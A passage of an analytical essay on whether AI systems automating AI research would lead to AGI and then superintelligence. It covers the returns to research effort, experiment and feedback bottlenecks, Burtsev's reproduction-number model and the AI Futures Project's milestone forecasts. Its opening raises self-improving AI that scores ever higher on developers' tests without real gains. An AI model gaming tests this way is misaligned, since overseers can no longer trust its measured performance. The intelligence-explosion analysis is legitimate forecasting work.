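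The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects AI that improves itself in isolation to score ever higher on its developers' tests without becoming much better at real work. Companies would have to get the missing data by deploying their models throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed's argument is about superintelligence, and it is weaker against AGI. An AI at the level of the median person has to do what ordinary people do, not win elections or design better military drones. Most people start a job with little practice at it and learn from instructions, colleagues and their own mistakes. If AI research produced a model that learned as efficiently as they do, the model could get its practice after becoming AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to acquire skills, so under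 that definition the model could count as AGI before it had practiced any job.

Reed anticipates this reply and asks how researchers would choose between two learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. They could use problems such as games, software projects and old exams. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup suggests that models can already learn some unfamiliar games quickly. But those games have fixed rules, and a method that works on them might fail in an office where people disagree about the goal.

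AI companies' customers already use models for ordinary work, and they could supply much of the practice Reed thinks is missing if they agreed to share the data. AGI would then come from research and deployment together. It would be hard to tell how much automated research had contributed, because human researchers could have used the same data.

Slow feedback is a related obstacle. An AI agent can test a change to a small training program in minutes, but a cell culture takes just as long to grow whether an AI or a person runs the experiment. Chan and colleagues note that advances in fields such as biology might depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that automation has gone furthest in computing and formal sciences, where machines can run and check the work. It warns against treating that progress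 as evidence that AI can do research in every field. In robotics and self-driving cars, for example, developers can't rely on simulation alone.

AGI might not need to overcome this obstacle, since the median person doesn't discover drugs. A system could learn as much biology as most people know, or far more, by reading what biologists have written. Slow experiments are a bigger problem for ASI, which has to outperform whole fields of experts and would often need results that nobody has yet.

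### Do gains in one area carry over to others?

A few researchers have measured whether automated improvements carry over to other tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tests an automated researcher called Arbor on improving a harness, the software that controls how a model searches and uses tools. Arbor could see results only from BrowseComp, a web-search test. The researchers then froze the code and ran it on two tests that Arbor had not used.

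| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, on questions held back from Arbor | 45.3% | 67.7% | 22.3 |
| HLE | 25.5% | 31.5% | 6 |
| DeepSearchQA | 61% | 69% | 8 |

The gains on the two new tests were about a quarter and a third of the gain on BrowseComp. The gain on DeepSearchQA is uncertain because the scores before and after have overlapping margins of error. Still, Arbor seems to have found changes that help beyond the test it was optimizing for. All three tests measure search agents, though, so the result is only weak evidence that better AI research would lead to better teaching or management.

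*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a much harder standard, that a general AI scientist should be able to move to new instruments, laboratories and scientific fields without months of expert programming. Recognising that a new problem needs a different approach counts for more than using the same optimisation method on it. Arbor's harness couldn't meet that standard in this test because the researchers had frozen it.

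Most work on automated research doesn't test for transfer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* points out that earlier projects mainly measured progress on a single research problem. Its experiments test whether an agent's experience with one machine-learning task helps it with the next. Even a clear positive result would be evidence only of transfer within AI research, which is much narrower than transfer to most jobs.

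Paleka argues from the history of language models that broad transfer may become rarer. Before large-scale training, developers aimed at particular skills. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained larger models on broad internet data, and many abilities improved together without anyone aiming at them individually. Since then, developers have gone back to choosing data and training environments for specific skills. Paleka thinks reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, may eventually produce broader gains. But he expects fewer accidental improvements than before, because the abilities models still lack are more specialised and less related to one another.

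Astra is excellent at mathematics but ranks low on workplace tasks, which fits this pattern, though one model is little evidence. But progress from 2019 to 2023 is a reason not to be too pessimistic, because it showed that a single training method can improve many unrelated skills at once. If automated researchers found another method like that, they would not need to improve AI at each job separately.

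### Could current methods run out before AGI?

One argument from an online forum is that AI will automate AI research but AGI won't follow. On this account, research at the leading companies consists largely of combining small variations on existing techniques, building training environments and doing mathematics that isn't very deep. Computers can score the results, so today's methods should be able to automate the work. But those methods may be "AGI-incomplete", meaning that no amount of refinement would make them produce AGI. Automated research would then reach the limit of current methods sooner but not get past it.

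In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gives more specific reasons to expect such a limit. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore thinks AI has to learn abstract descriptions of the world that leave out the details it can't predict, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

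LeCun also thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts how an action will change the state of the world. A system with one could plan for new situations. Language models instead depend on training that covers the situations they will face. Experts can write example answers to common questions, but some unusual questions will always be left out, and he says a system that seemed very clever can suddenly look stupid when asked one.

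LeCun argues that text alone is too little to learn from. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he told a summit in India in February 2026 that all public text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of visual information a child takes in by age four. People born blind also develop general intelligence, which weakens the comparison. But they learn from touch, sound and movement, so he could still be right that experience of the physical world matters.

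Some leaders of companies that build language models had similar doubts in January. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought current AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

LeCun's account is quite compatible with language models automating AI research. He told the Indian summit that they are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning. He also treats programs and proofs as special cases, because a system can rate its own work by running the program or checking the proof. An AI could be excellent at both and still be far from what he means by human-level intelligence.

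Events since February have weakened part of LeCun's case. He said then that agents can't exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this. Agents have since repaired machines and run hundreds of experiments in the shadow evaluation, and Astra has worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. They probably needed some ability to predict the effects of their actions to do this. His objection is stronger for the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video. But Google DeepMind's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

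Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) includes the reply that it doesn't really matter whether language models are the path to superintelligence, because large technology companies have to be good at them anyway. That may be sound business advice, but it doesn't answer LeCun's scientific claim.

A better reply is that AI could help discover whatever comes after language models. Research on world models also consists largely of writing code, running experiments and comparing results. A language model that understands video badly can still write the program that trains a video model. This is consistent with the forum argument, in which the last products of current methods might be tools powerful enough to make AGI much easier to find. Alternatives to language models also have funding. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs,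 has raised more than $1 billion to pursue his approach.

AI that has learned from today's researchers may nevertheless be better at refining their methods than at recognising when to abandon them. This would repeat the failure in the shadow evaluation on a much larger scale. Companies might also use their AI researchers mainly for small, reliable improvements to products they already sell.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a current method. LeCun says that systems that generate many possible answers and use a separate network to choose the best one are no longer pure language models. If researchers gradually add search, memory and world models, AGI could develop from language models even if he is right that pure ones never reach it. The claim that current methods are incomplete is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance which additions would count as new.

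LeCun also rejects AGI as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise. It proposes aiming for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do. This makes learning new skills the central requirement, which is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Automated research would still have to find a much better way of learning.

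### What would have to be true

The arguments for each of the two stages of the first-step view weaken the case for the other. If AI research depends mostly on quick checks and private company records, a narrow system could take it over, but there is less reason to expect that system to succeed in other fields. If research depends on broad judgement, an AI that can do it will probably be useful in many other jobs, but it may already be AGI.

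To take over most research before AGI, AI has to handle long projects, not only the short tasks within them. It could learn from records of past research which projects to choose and when to abandon them. Otherwise, people would have to keep making those choices without delaying the rest of the research.

For automated AI research to produce AGI, AI systems would have to be able to create abilities they lack themselves, as AlphaGo's builders did. They would need to find a way of learning that works where answers are hard to check, or build good training environments for most kinds of cognitive work. If some skills can only come from practice in real workplaces, AI companies would also need access to that practice. And AGI would have to arrive earlier than if human researchers had used the same chips and data.

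## Could AI research done by AI carry progress from AGI to ASI?

AI systems that do AI research could carry progress from AGI to ASI if they improve AI faster than further improvements get harder to find. Estimates from past research slightly favor this, but they are very uncertain, and they come from years when companies were also adding chips very quickly. Such a process need not start at AGI, and AI could also become superintelligent by other routes. The bridge view could therefore be wrong about what follows AGI, even if it is right that AGI comes first.

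### A workforce that can be copied

Raising and educating one human researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company that has trained an AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Once training ends, the chips used for it can run copies too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Within a few years the figure would probably be many millions.

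Chan and colleagues reach a similar number from the amount of text models produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

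This assumes that the first AI systems as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought considers a much less favourable case, in which an AI needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That would still roughly double a leading company's research staff, and the cost of running the copies would fall as the software improved.

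The copies also have to be good at research, and a system that only just met Google DeepMind's definition of AGI would not be. Under that definition, something else has to drive progress from AGI to an AI good enough at research for this process to begin.

Once AI systems do AI research, they look for better software, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training data, code and ways of using a finished model. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of the AI on the same chips, and better training makes each copy more capable. Either way, the AI systems can do more research and find the next improvement sooner. Better chips would help too, but new factories take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

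### When does progress speed up?

Machines that can design better machines might not set off the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because the improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

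Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the first six, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the next 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

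Researchers express this as the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

The condition for acceleration follows in a few lines. Let A be the level of software and S the cumulative effort. By the definition of r, and with suitable units,

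A = S^r

After full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The effort added per unit of time is therefore proportional to A:

dS/dt = kA

Here k is a constant. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

dA/dt = r × S^(r − 1) × kA

Since S = A^(1/r), the growth rate of the software is

(dA/dt) / A = rk × A^(1 − 1/r)

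If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the pace in early 2025.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
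|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 148 months | 29 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 38 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 26 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 21 months | 0.3 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts chips as well as software, already grows about tenfold a year. In their estimate, computing gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years. Automated research with r = 1 and no new chips would take five years, which is slower than today's progress. With r = 1.5 it would take a little over two years, and most of the time saved would come from the last few doublings.

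The starting speed matters as much as r. The table assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace people had already set, but millions of them might be much faster. Forethought's rough guess is that the first doubling after full automation would take a month or two. If it took one month, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and ten doublings would take about four months at r = 1.5 and 25 months at r = 0.8. The bridge view therefore doesn't strictly depend on r being above 1, because even a process that was slowing down could improve software a great deal before it faded.

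If r stayed at 1.5, the equation would make the software infinitely good after 29 months (again assuming the first doubling takes six months). Nobody expects this, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and r has to fall below 1 as the software approaches it. Forethought doubts that the limit is just above human ability. Humans are probably only the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. The first fully automated researchers will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

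Human population growth once sped up through a similar feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, point out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it. Population growth has since slowed, although food is more plentiful than ever, because people chose to have smaller families. An AI company could similarly break its own loop by using better software to serve more customers instead of running more AI researchers.

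### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. For three areas of AI research, Ho and Whitfill compared how fast efficiency improved with how fast the number of people publishing in the area grew. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

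Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed at these central values and nothing else slowed progress. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and they use a slightly more detailed equation than the one above, with a separate term, λ, for the effect of having more researchers work at the same time.

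They set λ at 1.4, which is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. One would expect less than twice as fast, since some of the extra researchers will duplicate each other's work. Growth models of this kind normally keep λ at or below 1, as the philosopher Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If λ is 1 and r stays at the average of about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That change is modest, but it shows how much the dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

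Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of authors is a crude measure of research effort, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. They also note that Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently people could train a model, whereas the number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run the model.

A more serious problem is that the number of chips was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some improvements make a big difference only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. If people found such improvements mainly because their computers kept getting bigger, r would be lower for AIs doing research with a fixed number of chips.

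The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out gains from post-training and from giving models better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. This may undervalue improvements in quality, since even a very large number of mediocre physicists might not have produced general relativity.

Forethought tries to take all this into account. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software vary more widely, for example from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Adding the gains that these studies miss raises its best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. It then cuts this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. The size of the cut is a judgement, but some cut is clearly needed, and Ho and Whitfill's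 range doesn't include one. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. A probability far from 50% is hard to justify when the estimates are this uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would need chips to test them, a constraint that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

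To see why, suppose an idea is worth testing only in a model at least a hundredth the size of the company's best one, measured in effective compute. The software then becomes ten times as efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a best model ten times as large. Each test must now be ten times as large too, which cancels the saving, so the company can run only as many tests as before, however many researchers it has. But if tests of the old size are still good enough, each one takes a tenth as much computing power, and the company can run ten times as many.

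Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In favour of small experiments, Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI already had that method, and it is harder to predict whether a new one will work at a size nobody has tried. The transformer's value, for example, would be easy to underestimate in small tests. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their attempt as inconclusive.

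Forethought also argues that abundant researchers would make better use of each experiment. They could catch bugs before an experiment started, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and study the results in much more depth. They could also work on things that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools. These savings are real but limited, because once a company has removed the bugs and abandoned the pointless experiments, it can't save that computing power again.

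### How fast can the loop turn?

If each new generation of AI researchers has to wait for a training run of three months or more, there can be at most four generations a year.

Companies have some ways around this. They can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again. They can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

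The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but Ord shows that the time each trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, limits progress. If that time is fixed, a year holds only so many generations, each bringing a finite improvement. Progress can become infinite on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

A fixed generation time can still allow very fast progress. Suppose each generation takes three months, the first doubles the software's efficiency, and the multiplier doubles with each generation after that. The four generations in the first year multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes the software 1,024 times as efficient by the end of the year. Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity in this case, but it doesn't rule out getting from AGI to ASI in a year.

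Ord also points out that models like the one above are about labour. They show how a company could gain far more AI researchers, not how those researchers could become far more intelligent. He accepts that the models may set a lower limit, because the AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was more useful. But a large number of systems that are each about as good as a person would not amount to ASI unless numbers alone were enough.

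### What if AI can't do everything, or can't tell whether it has improved?

By Amdahl's law, a few tasks that AI can't do could limit how much it speeds up research overall. Full automation would leave no such tasks, so the objection is that full automation might come long after AGI or never. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, partly answers this with a mathematical model. Chan and colleagues report its finding that explosive growth is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over research on both software and hardware quickly enough. But nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow everything else.

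Cunningham and colleagues describe what might happen if AI improved only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could therefore speed up sharply for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

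Another obstacle is feedback. To improve, an AI system needs a way to tell good work from bad, and for many skills it has relied on examples from human experts. Chan and colleagues warn that people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them. For instance, a mathematician can't write a model answer to a problem that no mathematician can solve.

AI can avoid this problem where a program can check its answers. A computer can check a formal proof even if no human has understood it, but it is unclear how many other skills can be checked this way. The problem is worse for ASI than for AGI because there are human examples of nearly everything an AGI has to do. An ASI has to outperform whole fields of experts, so at some point it will have no human examples to learn from.

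AI research could accelerate without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. After AGI, this might produce a system far better than people at coding, mathematics and AI research but only somewhat better at developing drugs or running a company. That system would not meet Google DeepMind's definition of ASI.

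### Is the loop already strong enough?

The derivation above begins after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask what happens while people still do part of it. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no more staff, chips or other outside resources.

Their condition multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is similar to r but counts the chips used for research as well as the researchers. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to total research effort, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get more efficient. If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Under full automation, if research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, the second and third quantities multiply to 1, and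 the condition is again that r must be above 1.

While people still do much of the work, a more capable AI adds less to total effort, so the product is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of working with AI, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

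The gains compound, so the gap between 9% and 15% a point widens as the index rises. If it rises 15 points in a year, research becomes about 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point and about eight times as productive at 15%.

The 15% is also uncertain. A point on the index is worth roughly 15% more effective compute, so the threshold is 15% only if the return to research is about 1. If the return were 1.5, the threshold would be about 10%, which today's feedback almost meets, and if it were 0.8, the threshold would be about 19%. The 9% is no more certain, because it relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates have been badly wrong before. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in September 2026, but it can't show how far below it was.

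Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't settle whether AI research done by AI could carry progress from AGI to ASI. Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, the company was also adding staff and chips, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions.

In practice, companies won't stop adding chips. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, and this second loop can make up for weakness in the first. Davidson and colleagues consider two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build the factories that make them. They give a chance of about 65% that the chip-design loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about 80% for the chip-production loop. They think the returns from separate loops can be added together, so they put the chance for all three together at about 90%.

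These are rough guesses, as Davidson and colleagues say. The loops that seem most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, since they depend on factories and robots. If ASI came this way, AI's work would still have carried progress from AGI to ASI, but over years rather than months.

### A threshold that is not a level of intelligence

Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that the threshold at which self-improvement takes off depends on the whole system of people, models and computers that produces the next AI. It need not fall at any particular level of ability, whereas the bridge view places it at AGI.

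Burtsev borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the number is lower. He defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain left after checking, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, 60% of that gain reaches the next model, and the remaining problems are 4% harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.6 × 10/4 = 1.5, and the improvement leads to a larger one. If only 30% of the gain reached the next model, R would be 0.75 and the effect would fade.

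Full automation isn't the threshold either. χ could be high in a laboratory where people quickly check and adopt AI's best ideas, and low in one where AI works entirely alone if most of its results were wrong. In the simplest version of the model, more money and chips speed up progress without changing R.

Burtsev works through several scenarios that differ only in a, the strength of the feedback from AI's own research. In all of them, he places AGI halfway between today's AI and the most that the current kind of AI could achieve, and ASI at 80% of the way. Without this feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he bases loosely on surveys of experts.

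| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI | When R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | Never |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | Never |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | For a while before AGI |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | From the start until some time after AGI |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | From the start until after ASI |

Burtsev chose the positions of AGI and ASI for illustration and had no direct measurements for setting the strength of the feedback, so these figures are not forecasts. The 72 years in the first row, for instance, follow from his assumption that progress gets very slow near the limit.

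The pattern is more informative than the dates. When a is 3, the self-amplifying period is over before AGI arrives, but AI's research still cuts the time from AGI to ASI from 72 years to about 12, because feedback too weak to amplify itself still speeds up the work. In the second row, where R never rises above 1, ASI still arrives about 22 years earlier, and AGI less than three years earlier. The benefits build up over time, so they are larger for the more distant goal. This is a reason to expect AI's research to matter more for reaching ASI than for reaching AGI.

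In none of these scenarios does R start below 1 at AGI and rise above 1 later, but it could. If researchers found a new kind of AI with much more room for improvement, σ would fall and R would jump. That could happen after AGI, and more than once. Burtsev also shows that improvements could amplify themselves across an industry even when R is below 1 at every company in it. One company's better tools would help its rivals, and some of the rivals' discoveries would then help that company.

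### Other routes from AGI to ASI

Recursive improvement is only one of the four routes to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, and several could operate at once.

Scaling is the simplest of the other three. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be 10 billion times as large in a decade. Part of that growth comes from better algorithms, which AI itself might discover. But cheaper chips and higher spending alone would multiply computing power by about 3.75 a year on the same figures, or more than 500,000-fold in ten years. If making an AGI larger also makes it more intelligent, this might be enough to reach ASI. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether it is, since each further gain in ability might need many times more computing power than the last.

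A paradigm shift would be a new kind of AI without the limits of today's systems. AI systems might discover it, in which case this route would overlap with recursive improvement, but people might discover it first. A single discovery could be enough to reach ASI, without a loop in which each system builds a better one.

The last route, large groups of AI systems working together, needs no improvement in the individual systems. Google DeepMind's bar for ASI amounts to about 500,000 years of work, if it means 50,000 experts working for ten years. If Chan and colleagues are right that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, they would put in that many hours in about nine days. The same hours wouldn't guarantee the same results, because some steps have to wait for others and 20 million researchers are hard to coordinate. The AI systems would also have to be as good as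 experts, not just the median person. But a company with expert-level AI might be able to build something close to an ASI from systems it already had.

The bridge view therefore depends partly on how quickly these other routes would work. If spending on chips keeps growing for a decade after AGI, scaling might produce ASI anyway, and AI's research would only bring it forward by a few years. If investors lose patience or electricity runs short, better software could be the main route left, and AI systems doing research would be its most plentiful source.

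## Which do forecasters expect first?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published the fullest account of the order it expects. It forecasts that AI will take over AI research before it matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, the stage its charts label "AGI". This is the order expected under the first-step view. But the project largely built this order into its model as an assumption, and most other well-known forecasts give a date for only one of the two events.

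### Why most forecasts can't settle the order

Telling whether forecasters expect automated AI research or AGI first requires dates for both events from the same person or model, under stated definitions. Dates from different groups may differ only because one group is more optimistic. For example, if one group expects automated research in 2028 and another expects AGI in 2040, the second group might not expect automated research until 2045.

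Small changes in a definition can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. This is odd, since a machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents gave the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which the event would reach a given probability.

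Even when two medians come from the same forecaster, they don't show how likely the forecaster thinks each event is to come first. Someone whose medians are 2030 for automated research and 2031 for AGI might still think there is a 40% chance that AGI comes first. Finding that probability requires asking the forecaster directly, or using a model to simulate both events many times and counting how often each comes first.

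### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term "AGI" because people define it so differently. It forecasts these milestones instead:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace the company's researchers too, with research taste as good as that of the best of them |
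| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The project measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median one, a SIAR has to be nine above the median. An AC may also use only 5% of the company's computing power, and a SAR only 1% for choosing and interpreting experiments. A system that could do the work but needed more computing power than this would not count.

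The test for a SAR is easier to pass than "replace the researchers" suggests. A company has a SAR roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI. That company might still do better with both, so a SAR could arrive while human researchers still added something, which falls short of full automation as defined earlier. The test for an AC could likewise be passed while humans still added something.

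TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. That is much more demanding than Google DeepMind's median-human standard for AGI, which a system could meet before it became a SAR. TED-AI also excludes physical work, which OpenAI's definition seems to include.

The project's definition of ASI is also easier to meet than Google DeepMind's, because it requires a system to outperform the best individuals rather than whole fields of experts. A forecast that ASI will soon follow TED-AI therefore doesn't imply that a system will soon meet Google DeepMind's standard.

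### What determines the gaps

The project originally estimated when the AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter of the curve, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the estimated arrival from 2028 to 2049.

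In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the AC. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the project prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an AC corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the AC in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the project's forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit what they already believed.

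The gap between the AC and the SAR depends mainly on research taste. Once AI has automated coding, the company can run experiments faster, but it still needs people to choose and interpret them. The gap is short if AI has good taste when it automates coding and that taste improves quickly. It is longer if the company lacks the chips to run experiments as fast as AI can code them.

For progress to keep speeding up after the SAR, AI's taste has to improve faster than good ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 model, with co-author Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the formula from the previous section, so progress would slow down. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Getting from SAR to ASI took months in some simulations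 and much longer in others, where progress faded until the company had more chips.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of about five years from AC to ASI, but his own estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland expected AI to also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power. In August the project updated the model to include the time needed to retrain an AI system before it can benefit from new methods, which made very fast progress less likely.

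### Does the model discover the order or assume it?

The AI Futures Project simulates AI's ability to do AI research in some detail and then converts it into general ability, a step it calls "very rough". One input is how far beyond a SAR a system must go to become a TED-AI, so TED-AI comes after the SAR by construction. The simulations can show how long the gap might be under various assumptions, but they are not independent evidence that automated research comes first.

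Kokotajlo has given a reason for the order that doesn't depend on the model. In December 2025 he thought two limitations of current AI might be serious: it learns little on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. He doubted that either had to be solved before AI could do nearly all AI research. He thought companies could train much larger versions of existing systems on many more practice tasks, update them often, and let them learn from the experience of every deployed copy. He expected the faster research to soon produce new kinds of AI that overcame the remaining limitations.

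This clearly states the first-step view, including its claim about cause. It also applies to lower bars for AGI than TED-AI, because a system that couldn't learn an unfamiliar job might fall short of those too. But it assumes that AI can invent what it lacks, and the agents in the shadow evaluation were poor at open-ended research.

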